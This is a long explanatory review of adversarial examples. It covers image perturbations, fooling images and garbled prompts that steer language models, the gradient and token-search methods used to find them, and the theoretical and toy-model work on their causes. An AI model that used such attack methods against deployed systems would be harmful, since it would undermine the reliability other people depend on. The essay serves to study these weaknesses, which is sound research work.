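# Are inputs that fool AI but mean nothing to people a property of all neural networks, or of language models in particular?

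## The question and what each answer predicts

An adversarial example is an input built by search to make an AI system give an answer its designers would call wrong. Most research on such inputs concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots. The part of the input that causes the error often means nothing to people, such as faint speckle over a photograph or a line of broken words. Researchers have known about these inputs since 2013, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the basic mechanism. Researchers also haven't settled how widely the problem extends. It may affect every neural network, or language models may have their own version, which comes from the way they learn from text or from the later training that makes them play an assistant.

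The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed its pixels by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look the same to people, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, labelled the original a panda and the altered copy, with high confidence, a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reprints both pictures.

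Other inputs contain nothing to recognise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents "fooling images" that look like television static, which a well-known network classified as familiar objects with at least 99% confidence.

Language models provide a different kind of example. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took the request "Name two ways to aerate soil" and searched for another string that gets similar answers from the model. They found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno".

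These inputs involve different failures, and the soil prompt may not be a failure at all. With the panda, the network is too sensitive and changes its answer where people see no change. With the soil prompt, the answer stays the same even though people see nearly everything change, which suggests too little sensitivity. But the garbled prompt still contains "aerate", "soil" and "ways" (the last with stray letters attached to its end), so the model may be using real content, much as a patient human reader could. Static has no content to recover and no original to compare it with, so the failure there is unjustified confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished perturbed photographs from what they called "rubbish class examples", though they thought that one explanation covered both. That claim needs separate evidence for each kind of input.

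It can be hard to tell whether an input means nothing to people. Fortune (2026) reported on images that researchers had optimised, starting from random noise, to put language models into a "very happy state", and said such an image may look like static to a human. Yet *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and Mazeika, 2026) lists captions for its images such as "Vibrant illustration of a smiling woman holding a laughing baby." If people can see the baby too, the image is not meaningless to them, so researchers need to test this with people before building a theory on it.

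### How an attacker finds such inputs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue) and passes them through layers that multiply them by weights, add them up and apply a slightly nonlinear function to the result. The output is another set of numbers. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error with a score called the loss, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

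A classifier outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 90% cat and 4% dog. A language model similarly takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training on text alone yields a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training, the stage that usually follows. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the weights until the Assistant's replies are the kind they want.

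Training depends on the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each of a network's weights to raise or lower a chosen output. An attacker uses the same calculation to change the input instead. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the smoothness that lets engineers train a network also exposes it to attack.

Suppose that brightening one pixel by a single step raises the gibbon score by 0.001, and that brightening its neighbour lowers it by 0.001. By brightening the first and darkening the second, the attacker raises the score by only 0.002. But a picture for a typical large classifier holds 150,528 numbers, and if changing each one adds 0.001, the score rises by about 150.

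Real networks are not this regular, and the gradient shifts as the picture changes, so attackers usually take many small steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out the standard procedure, projected gradient descent (which, despite its name, climbs the loss):

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down. The step size is α, and Π limits each pixel's total change to the permitted amount. Durgule took 20 steps, each a quarter of the permitted change.

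The same gradient ascent works without a starting photograph. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) began with random pixel values and adjusted them to raise the network's "cat" probability until it passed 90%, keeping every pixel within the valid range. The result still looks like noise to people.

Gradient methods are harder to apply to text than to images. Images form a continuous domain, so the methods apply to them directly, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Text is made of discrete tokens, and no token lies 3% of the way from "soil" to "sand". Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) computed which replacements looked most promising at each position. They then drew a batch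 of strings that each differed by one swap, ran models on all of them, kept the best and repeated.

All these searches need access to the model's weights, and NIST calls attacks with such access white-box attacks. Someone who can only query a system can still build the input on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer matters for theory as well as security, because an input that works on two separately trained systems can hardly be a quirk of one of them.

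### How large a change is

Researchers limit the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds, and they mostly measure it in one of two ways. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, and L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. For example, an attacker might take an image of four pixels with brightness 100, 150, 200 and 50, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and change it to 103, 147, 203 and 47. The L∞ distance is 3, and the L2 distance is √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. If the attacker instead changes only the first pixel, from 100 to 106, the L2 distance is still 6, but the L∞ distance doubles to 6.

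Salvatore and colleagues used the most common limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under this limit, an attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Each photograph holds 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the full 8 steps moves the photograph a straight-line distance of about 1.7, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Two pictures of random static are typically about 22.6 apart, so even an attacker who alters every pixel stays close to the original photograph.

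What counts as a small change depends on the pictures. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 on the same 0-to-1 scale, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and people can still read the result. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a fixed limit. Nobody can try every permitted change, so the published figures are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues note, and a better attack can lower them.

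Robust accuracy measures how often a network is right on inputs that have been changed slightly, such as the altered panda photo. It doesn't cover fooling images, which have no original to compare against, or unreadable prompts, which differ from their plain versions in almost every token. A network could therefore score well on robust accuracy and still label static as a cat.

### The 2013 discovery

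Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, by straight-line distance, such that the network labelled x + r as l. They found close, hard-to-see solutions for every network and every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, all chosen at random, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps in 255. (Their distortion is the straight-line distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so that it does not grow with the size of the picture.)

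Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable to people, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06, chosen by search, reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change mattered far more than its size.

Simple linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, also failed, at a distortion of 0.062 against 0.058 for a small network with two hidden layers, so depth is not necessary for the problem. Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether inputs that fool one network fool another. They split 60,000 digit images into halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Inputs that fooled one network every time fooled the network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, that rose to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7% errors. The inputs did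 transfer, but only slightly when the changes were smallest, which the later habit of calling them "universal" tends to hide.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues found a year later that they fill broad, continuous regions, which can be reached by changing an image far enough in the right direction.

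### Four candidate answers

One possibility is that any learner with high-dimensional inputs has this weakness, including people. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the effect for a linear model. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can shift the total by ε × m × n. This shift grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. The calculation doesn't depend on the model having neurons or processing language. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* draws a parallel with human perceptual illusions, which would fit this view. Salvatore and colleagues stress that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, which counts against it.

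A narrower answer is that these inputs are a property of neural networks as engineers now train them. Most technical explanations are of this kind. Goodfellow and colleagues point to network parts that behave almost linearly, which engineers choose because they make training easy. Gorton and Lewis point to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. Salvatore and colleagues think that networks assign far too much of the space of possible images to each class. These explanations propose different mechanisms, none of which depends on language.

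The cause may instead lie in learning from text. Duan and colleagues call the reading of garbled strings an "inherent property" of language models and think the strings carry features the models can use. This doesn't explain the panda, but it is at least plausible for the soil prompt. A model that learns to predict web pages has to cope with typos, code and half-translated sentences, and it could learn to recover meaning from garbled text as a result.

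The last possible explanation is that a strange string works by affecting the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues explain much of an assistant's behaviour through its persona, but they doubt that explanation here and suspect faults in the underlying network.

More than one of these answers can be true. For instance, networks in general might be easy to steer with odd inputs, while learning from text determines which odd inputs work on a language model.

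A general weakness is not necessarily unavoidable, since it can appear in every network anyone has trained and still be absent from networks that someone could train. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point with a theorem that a network with one large enough hidden layer can represent any function to any accuracy, including functions that resist attack. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function. They also tested an RBF network, a model whose output is high only near a learned centre and falls away in all directions. It never assigned random static to a digit with more than 50% probability, whereas an ordinary network did so 98% of the time. On perturbed digits it was still wrong 55% of the time, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, it generalised poorly, and their attempts at deep versions trained badly. So high-dimensional input does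 not force a model to be confidently wrong, though in 2014 nobody knew how to prevent such confident mistakes without losing accuracy.

| If the cause is… | Systems without language | Base models | People | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional input to any learner | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps with different inputs | Not guaranteed |
| Neural networks as now trained | Yes | Yes | No, or far less | Between networks with similar training data, with or without language |
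| Learning from text | No | Yes | Only where readable words remain | Between language models |
| The Assistant persona | No | No | No | Between assistants with similar characters, but not to base models |

The table is useful only for comparing failures of the same kind. A perturbed photograph that fools an image classifier shows that systems without language have that weakness, but it doesn't explain why a language model answers the soil prompt. The base-model column is also easy to misread, because a base model will imitate an assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue with one.

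The column for people is the hardest to fill in fairly, because attackers can follow a network's exact gradient for thousands of steps, but nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. If people seem immune, that may be partly because no one has been able to search for their weak spots in the same way.

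## Mathematical proofs about networks in general

An experiment can show that a particular network fails, while a proof can cover every network that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built. Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind, but often don't know whether real data and networks meet the assumptions.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds η₁ to the first input, η₂ to the second and so on, the output changes by

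w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Suppose the attacker may change no input by more than ε. To push the output up as far as possible, the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then equals ε times the size of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the output rises by ε × m × n.

For a picture made up of 150,528 numbers, with an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255 (the smallest step in an ordinary image file), the output moves by about 5.9. In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, the output is the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 5.9 raises a probability of 5% to 95%.

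If the attacker decided by coin toss whether to move each input up or down, most of the terms would cancel. The total would grow only with the square root of n and would typically be about 0.015 here, assuming all the weights are the same size. The chosen direction is 388 times as effective. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar gap between random noise and chosen changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. For networks with several layers, they used the signs of the gradient instead of the signs of the weights. A single step made one such network misclassify 89.4% of digits. They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs.

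The shift in the output may be too small to change the label. If "panda" leads "gibbon" by 50, for example, a shift of 5.9 leaves the label as "panda". The calculation also assumes that the average weight stays the same as n grows. Engineers usually start training from random weights of typical size 1/√n, which keeps the output in a sensible range however many inputs there are. With weights of that size, the attacker's shift grows only in proportion to √n, and in the example it would be about 1.2.

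### Classes that fill the space

Other theorems assume nothing about how a classifier works and rely on geometry. Take the northern half of a globe and add every point within a tenth of a radius of it. The enlarged region covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph), the same small step beyond one half takes in all but one point in 7 million. That figure follows from a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied to classifiers in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

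In a space with a property called concentration of measure, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half of the space. Suppose a classifier labels less than half of the space "cat". Everything else then fills more than half, so almost every point in the cat region is close to the region's edge.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate Shafahi and colleagues' main theorem with a corrected exponent. Each input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier gives every possible input exactly one label, and it gives the class in question less than half of the space. The members of the class must not bunch together too tightly: their probability density may nowhere exceed a bound U, where U = 1 means that the class covers the whole space evenly. Then a random member of the class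 either has the wrong label already or has an adversarial example within straight-line distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The proof assumes nothing about a network's architecture or training. For a class that covers the space evenly, moving each image by a distance of at most 1.7 is enough to get all but about one in 90,000 misclassified. An attacker can move a CIFAR-10 photograph about that far under the usual limit. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, n, but the distance from corner to corner of the space is √n, so a fixed distance becomes relatively smaller as pictures grow.

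The theorem is much weaker when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as the usual CIFAR-10 limit does. At a limit of 8 steps out of 255, the formula gives a negative probability, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions nearly match the bound, so a better proof would not improve the bound much.

For straight-line distance, the result depends on U. If every pixel in a class of small photographs stays within the darker half of its range, the class fills at most 1/2^3,072 of the space, so U is at least 2^3,072. The theorem then guarantees nothing until the distance reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two pictures of random static, 22.6.

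Real classes appear to be even more confined. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around the pictures in each class, aligned with the main directions in which the pictures vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume of the box was about e^(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 × 96. Even at the lower rate, the theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change per pixel is about half of the full range, whereas real attacks succeeded with typical changes of 0.001 to 0.01. The volumes are rough, because the team had only 300 photographs of each seed and had to add flipped, cropped and filtered copies. But the theorem requires changes at least 50 times larger than those that worked in real attacks, and better sampling seems unlikely to close that gap.

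So a robust classifier for such pictures may exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that one exists if each class lies almost entirely within a small enough region and the regions are far enough apart. The box volumes support the first condition, but nobody has a practical way to check the second for real photographs.

Attacks still got easier as pictures got larger. The team made copies of the same images at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and trained 16 classifiers at each size. For the most robust classifier at each size, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. The pattern the theorem predicts therefore appeared where its assumptions fail, and the team leaves open whether geometry, data or network design is responsible.

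An earlier result from Shafahi and colleagues suggests that resolution alone does not explain why classifiers are easy to fool. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change the mean squared change needed to fool the best possible classifier. Ordinary training still produced classifiers that were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so it did not find the equally robust classifier that must have existed.

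### Networks with random weights

Another line of work drops the assumptions about data and studies networks before any training. The network outputs one number, whose sign determines which of two classes it assigns to the input. An untrained network's outputs can't be judged right or wrong, so these theorems are about sensitivity rather than error. Because the network has never been trained on any data, learning from text can't be the cause of its sensitivity.

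A random linear function shows how large the perturbation has to be. Let x be an input with d values and length ‖x‖ (its straight-line distance from zero), and let the weights have typical size s. The output's size is typically about s × ‖x‖, and the output changes by about s × √d for each unit that x moves along the gradient. An attacker therefore needs to move x by about ‖x‖/√d to change the output's sign. For a picture with 150,528 values, that distance is 1/388 of ‖x‖, or about 0.26%.

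*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that a step of about this size also works on random two-layer networks, provided the layers are not exponentially wide. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the limit on width and allowed a much broader range of activation functions, the nonlinear functions that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

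These results concern fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every input. Many image classifiers are instead convolutional: they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, extended the results to convolutional networks with an argument about rotations. Random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so an input and a randomly rotated copy of it have the same chance of producing any given output. For some activation functions, exactly half of the rotated copies get each sign. By concentration of measure, nearly every copy is then close to one with the opposite sign. Because the randomness is in the weights, the proof works for any fixed input and does not need a bound like U.

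Daniely's proof gave no method for finding the perturbation, and its size was not the smallest possible. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, fixed both problems. With at least 95% probability, one gradient step of about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign. They sketch the idea for an attacker who follows the gradient continuously:

1. The output at the starting input is no larger than some constant a.
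2. The gradient there has length at least C.
3. Within distance 2a/C of the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips.

The length of the picture grows with its size, but the constants do not. The theorem does not give numerical values for the constants.

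The word "most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, and the result covers only an unusual kind of network. The number of layers is fixed and the activation function must be smooth, which rules out the popular ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero). Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU too. The number of values at each position must be at least of the order of the logarithm of the number of positions, and it must not grow much from layer to layer. By contrast, a colour photograph has three values per position, and ordinary image classifiers expand them to dozens in the first layer.

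### What training finds

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues object that these theorems cannot explain why trained networks have adversarial examples, because trained networks are not random. The objection is weaker for lazy training, in which a network's weights barely move from their random starting values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that such networks remain vulnerable whatever algorithm is used to train them.

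Frei and colleagues instead proved a theorem about training. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The network has two layers with ReLU and can be any width. Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps and continues after the network fits all the examples. The network it approaches classifies new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its classification of nearly all of them. Frei and colleagues also built a network of the same type by hand, with one neuron for each cluster, that withstands changes of up to √d/8. With many clusters, training therefore produces a network far more fragile than it needs to be. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had proved this kind of fragility only for the training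 examples.

The cause is easier to see at the scale used in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024). Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, each centred at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis. A network whose neurons respond to the average of a whole class in effect compares the sum of the first 50 coordinates with the sum of the other 50. An input at the centre of the first cluster scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. If an attacker lowers each of the first 50 coordinates by 0.01 and raises each of the others by 0.01, both scores become 0.5. This change has length 0.1, although the nearest cluster of the other class is 1.4 away. The linear argument applies here too, with cluster directions in place of pixels.

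In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the same perturbation (added or subtracted, depending on the class) works on nearly every input and on every network that training could approach, so it would also transfer between two networks trained separately on such data. But high-dimensional data do not make every learner vulnerable. When the clusters are tight, fooling a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, takes a change of order √d. The network's weakness also doesn't come from a lack of room, as it would in superposition, because there are fewer clusters than dimensions and adding neurons doesn't help.

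Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that ordinary gradient descent, starting from small random weights, makes neurons average the cluster centres. They also proved that if the labels identify each example's cluster, rather than only its class, the same kind of training produces a classifier with the best possible order of robustness. In a photo task, this would be like labelling each dog's breed instead of just "dog".

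Min and Vidal kept the labels and changed the activation function, so that a neuron responds much less when the input points away from its weights. In the example with 100 clusters, they expect training to produce a classifier that withstands changes of up to about 0.7, half the distance between clusters. They proved that this classifier is robust, but they only conjecture that training reaches it, based on partial analysis and experiments. In both cases, changing how the network is trained or built removes the weakness while the dimension stays the same. The proofs cover two-layer networks and artificial data, so they don't show that either change would work as well in a large image classifier.

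Training can also approach a robust solution extremely slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two neurons and two training examples, the numbers −1 and 1. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, which lies at 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/ln(t). Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion. Each input is a single number, so this slowness does not depend on high-dimensional inputs.

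A gap between average and worst-case performance also occurs outside neural networks. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum. Their training examples share one useful signal, but each also has its own irrelevant variation, and the trained model keeps some of that variation. A random test input barely overlaps with what the model kept, so the average error can be low, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that aligns with it. Removing this sensitivity takes more training examples than achieving a low average error does.

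### Brains, static and tokens

The concentration theorems cover any way of dividing pictures into classes, so they would apply to a brain as much as to a network. If photographs filled the space as the theorems require, equally small changes to a picture would fool people too, though perhaps not the same changes that fool a network. Either people have adversarial examples that nobody has found, or photographs don't meet the assumption. The volume estimates suggest that photographs don't meet it. People can also decline to answer, and Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier can escape their theorem by answering "I don't know" for most of the space, although an attacker could still push pictures into that category.

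Fooling images need a different argument, since all of these theorems concern inputs close to a given one. The set of inputs that a network classifies as "cat" with high confidence, its perceptual manifold, can be huge even if photographs of cats fill almost none of the space of possible inputs. The network that Frei and colleagues built by hand doesn't have this problem. Each of its neurons outputs zero unless the input overlaps strongly with one cluster, so random static almost always produces an output of zero.

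The proofs help least with language models. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers and then does continuous calculations on them, so a tiny change to those numbers might well have the effects that the theorems describe. But a user can only enter tokens, and moving a token's numbers by 0.26% of their length would almost never produce the numbers of another token.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a closer result for attackers who can change a few values by any amount. If a class is evenly spread and each input has n values, changing s of them is enough to fool the classifier with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−s²/n). For the formula to give 99%, an attacker would need to change 128 of the 3,072 values in a small photograph. If it also held for tokens, which the theorem doesn't establish, the attacker would need to change 11 tokens in a prompt of 20, or 103 in a prompt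 of 2,000. Readable text is a tiny fraction of all possible token strings, so the assumption of even spread is probably worse for text than for photographs. The theorem is also about small changes that alter the answer, whereas in the garbled soil prompt nearly every token changes and the answer stays the same.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves a theorem about prompting transformers, the network design behind most language models, when the layers that combine information across tokens have random weights. With the right prompt, such a network can approximate a broad class of functions, even though it has learned nothing from text and has no Assistant persona. But the prompts are "soft", meaning lists of numbers that need not match any token, so the theorem doesn't show that a string someone could type would do the same.

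## Small networks whose features can be counted

Nobody has a full list of a large classifier's features, the patterns it detects and uses. Some researchers therefore train very small networks on artificial data, so that they can choose the features themselves and see from the weights how the network stores each one. They have used these "toy models" to test superposition, one proposed cause of adversarial examples.

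### Why features overlap

A layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If the directions can be slightly off right angles, many more fit, and the number that fit grows exponentially with the length of the list. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than the layer has numbers.

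The cost is interference. Suppose feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ. When the next layer looks for feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions: 0 at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The sum is a false signal from features that have nothing to do with j.

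The false signal stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head. When few features are present at once, few terms add to the false signal. The network can then subtract a small constant (a negative bias), which pushes small false signals below zero, and ReLU removes them.

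Elhage and colleagues showed that trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features in an opposite pair rarely interfere with each other. When only one is present, the other receives a negative signal, which ReLU removes, so the network makes an error only when both are present.

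An attacker can exploit the overlaps. Suppose 99 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, which is about the overlap when 100 features are spread as evenly as possible through 50 dimensions. (Some overlaps would be negative, and the attacker would lower those features instead of raising them.) An ordinary input with three of the 99 at full strength adds a false signal of 0.3 to the target, and a bias of −0.3 cancels it. If the attacker instead raises all 99 by 0.1, each adds 0.01 to the target, for a total of 0.99. After the bias, the network's output for the target is 0.69, although the target is absent. The straight-line length of this change is √(99 × 0.01), or about 0.995. A change of the same length to just one of the 99 would add only about 0.1 to the target, and the bias would remove it.

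This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with overlaps in place of weights. The attacker could also raise the target by 0.995, but then the input would contain the target. Interference from unrelated features produces nearly the same signal, which would explain why the change looks like noise to people. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of computing with superposed features, also distinguishes reliability from robustness. The guarantees that such a layer works reliably assume that the active features are drawn without regard to how the directions overlap, but an attacker can choose features to suit the overlaps.

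When Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with changes 10% as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They noted that more training data might not help, because superposition remains the best solution for sparse data no matter how many examples there are. They were reluctant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

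### 100 features in 20 units

Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in August 2025. Their network takes in 100 numbers, each a feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units and is trained to rebuild them from those units. They varied superposition by training 30 copies and changing how often each feature was present in the data, from 100% of the time to 10%. Rarer features led to more superposition. To attack a model, they added a little random noise to the input and then took one gradient step, 10% as long as the average input, in the direction that most increased the rebuilding error. They compared each model's vulnerability with that of the model whose features were always present.

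They measured superposition as features per dimension. In these models a stored feature has weights whose squares add up to about 1, and a dropped feature has weights near 0. The sum of all the squared weights therefore roughly counts the stored features, and dividing by the number of hidden units gives features per dimension:

‖W‖² / m, with m = 20

The paper's printed formula divides by n, which the paper defines as the number of features, 100. A network that stored all 100 features would score only 1, yet scores above 1 are supposed to indicate superposition. Dividing by the 20 hidden units, as Elhage and colleagues do, gives the same network a score of 5, so the printed formula looks like a notation error.

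Vulnerability rose with superposition. The correlation was about 0.99 for the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. The gradient attack showed the same trend, except that vulnerability clearly dropped when the models stored their features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis list this drop among the findings they can't explain. It means that a network's vulnerability depends on how its features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

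Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs that the attacker starts from, which makes the models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because ReLU blocks more of the attack when fewer features are present. They also tested the reverse direction by training new models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These models became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference. Some of the new models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

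Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, with a different attack, and superposition vanished only when the attacks were 80% as long as the input. So adversarial training reduces superposition, but at ordinary attack sizes much of it remains.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment with the same 100 features and 20 units, and again found less superposition after adversarial training. The models reduced it by dropping features. The result covers four levels of sparsity, from 78% to 90%. Elimadi chose these levels because the difference between ordinary and adversarial training disappears when features are much more or much less common.

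Elimadi also made data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and at every level the adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This fits the theory of Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict well but that small perturbations can reverse. But the test made that outcome very likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, whereas the recipe for the data implies attacks about 1 unit long. Since the attacks were at least about five times as large as the weak features, storing those features would have had little benefit.

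### A stand-in for superposition in ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis then turned to ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Since nobody knows its full list of features, they used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder, the middle layer is wider than the input (eight times as wide here), but only a few of its units can be active at once. Researchers train it on the numbers that a layer of another network produces, hoping that each middle unit will come to match one feature.

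If a layer packs in more features, the autoencoder has more to copy with the same few active units, so its copies should be worse. Gorton and Lewis therefore took a low copying error as a sign of little superposition. They tested ResNet18s that another team had trained to withstand attacks of four strengths, including zero. The copies were more accurate for more robust classifiers, whether the autoencoder was allowed 8, 16 or 32 active units.

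This covers only one direction of cause, since the classifiers differed in robustness and the stand-in for superposition changed with it. Showing that superposition makes ResNet18 fragile would require reducing it directly, which no one knows how to do, and checking whether the network became harder to fool. Something other than a change in superposition might also lower the copying error, though Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing else. For example, adversarial training might make a classifier ignore fine texture, which could make its layers both easier to copy and harder to attack.

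They also counted active autoencoder units on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 units on average. The average was 128 after a single-step attack and 351 after a stronger, multi-step attack, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. These figures reflect a September 2025 correction of a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference. However, an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce ordinary images may also activate many units for any unfamiliar input.

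### Predicting which attack will work

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, October 2025, revised for a 2026 conference) examines in more detail how the features are arranged. The researchers gave a small network some numbers as evidence for each of several classes. The correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it answers. This design lets anyone recompute the correct label after an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

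For such a network they derived the best perturbation for making class k overtake class j:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to detect the two classes. If evidence for a third class overlaps with the difference between these directions, the attacker should change that evidence too. Ordinary gradient attacks found almost the same perturbations as predicted, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0.

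Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the weakness. The formula would hold for a linear network of this kind even if no directions overlapped.

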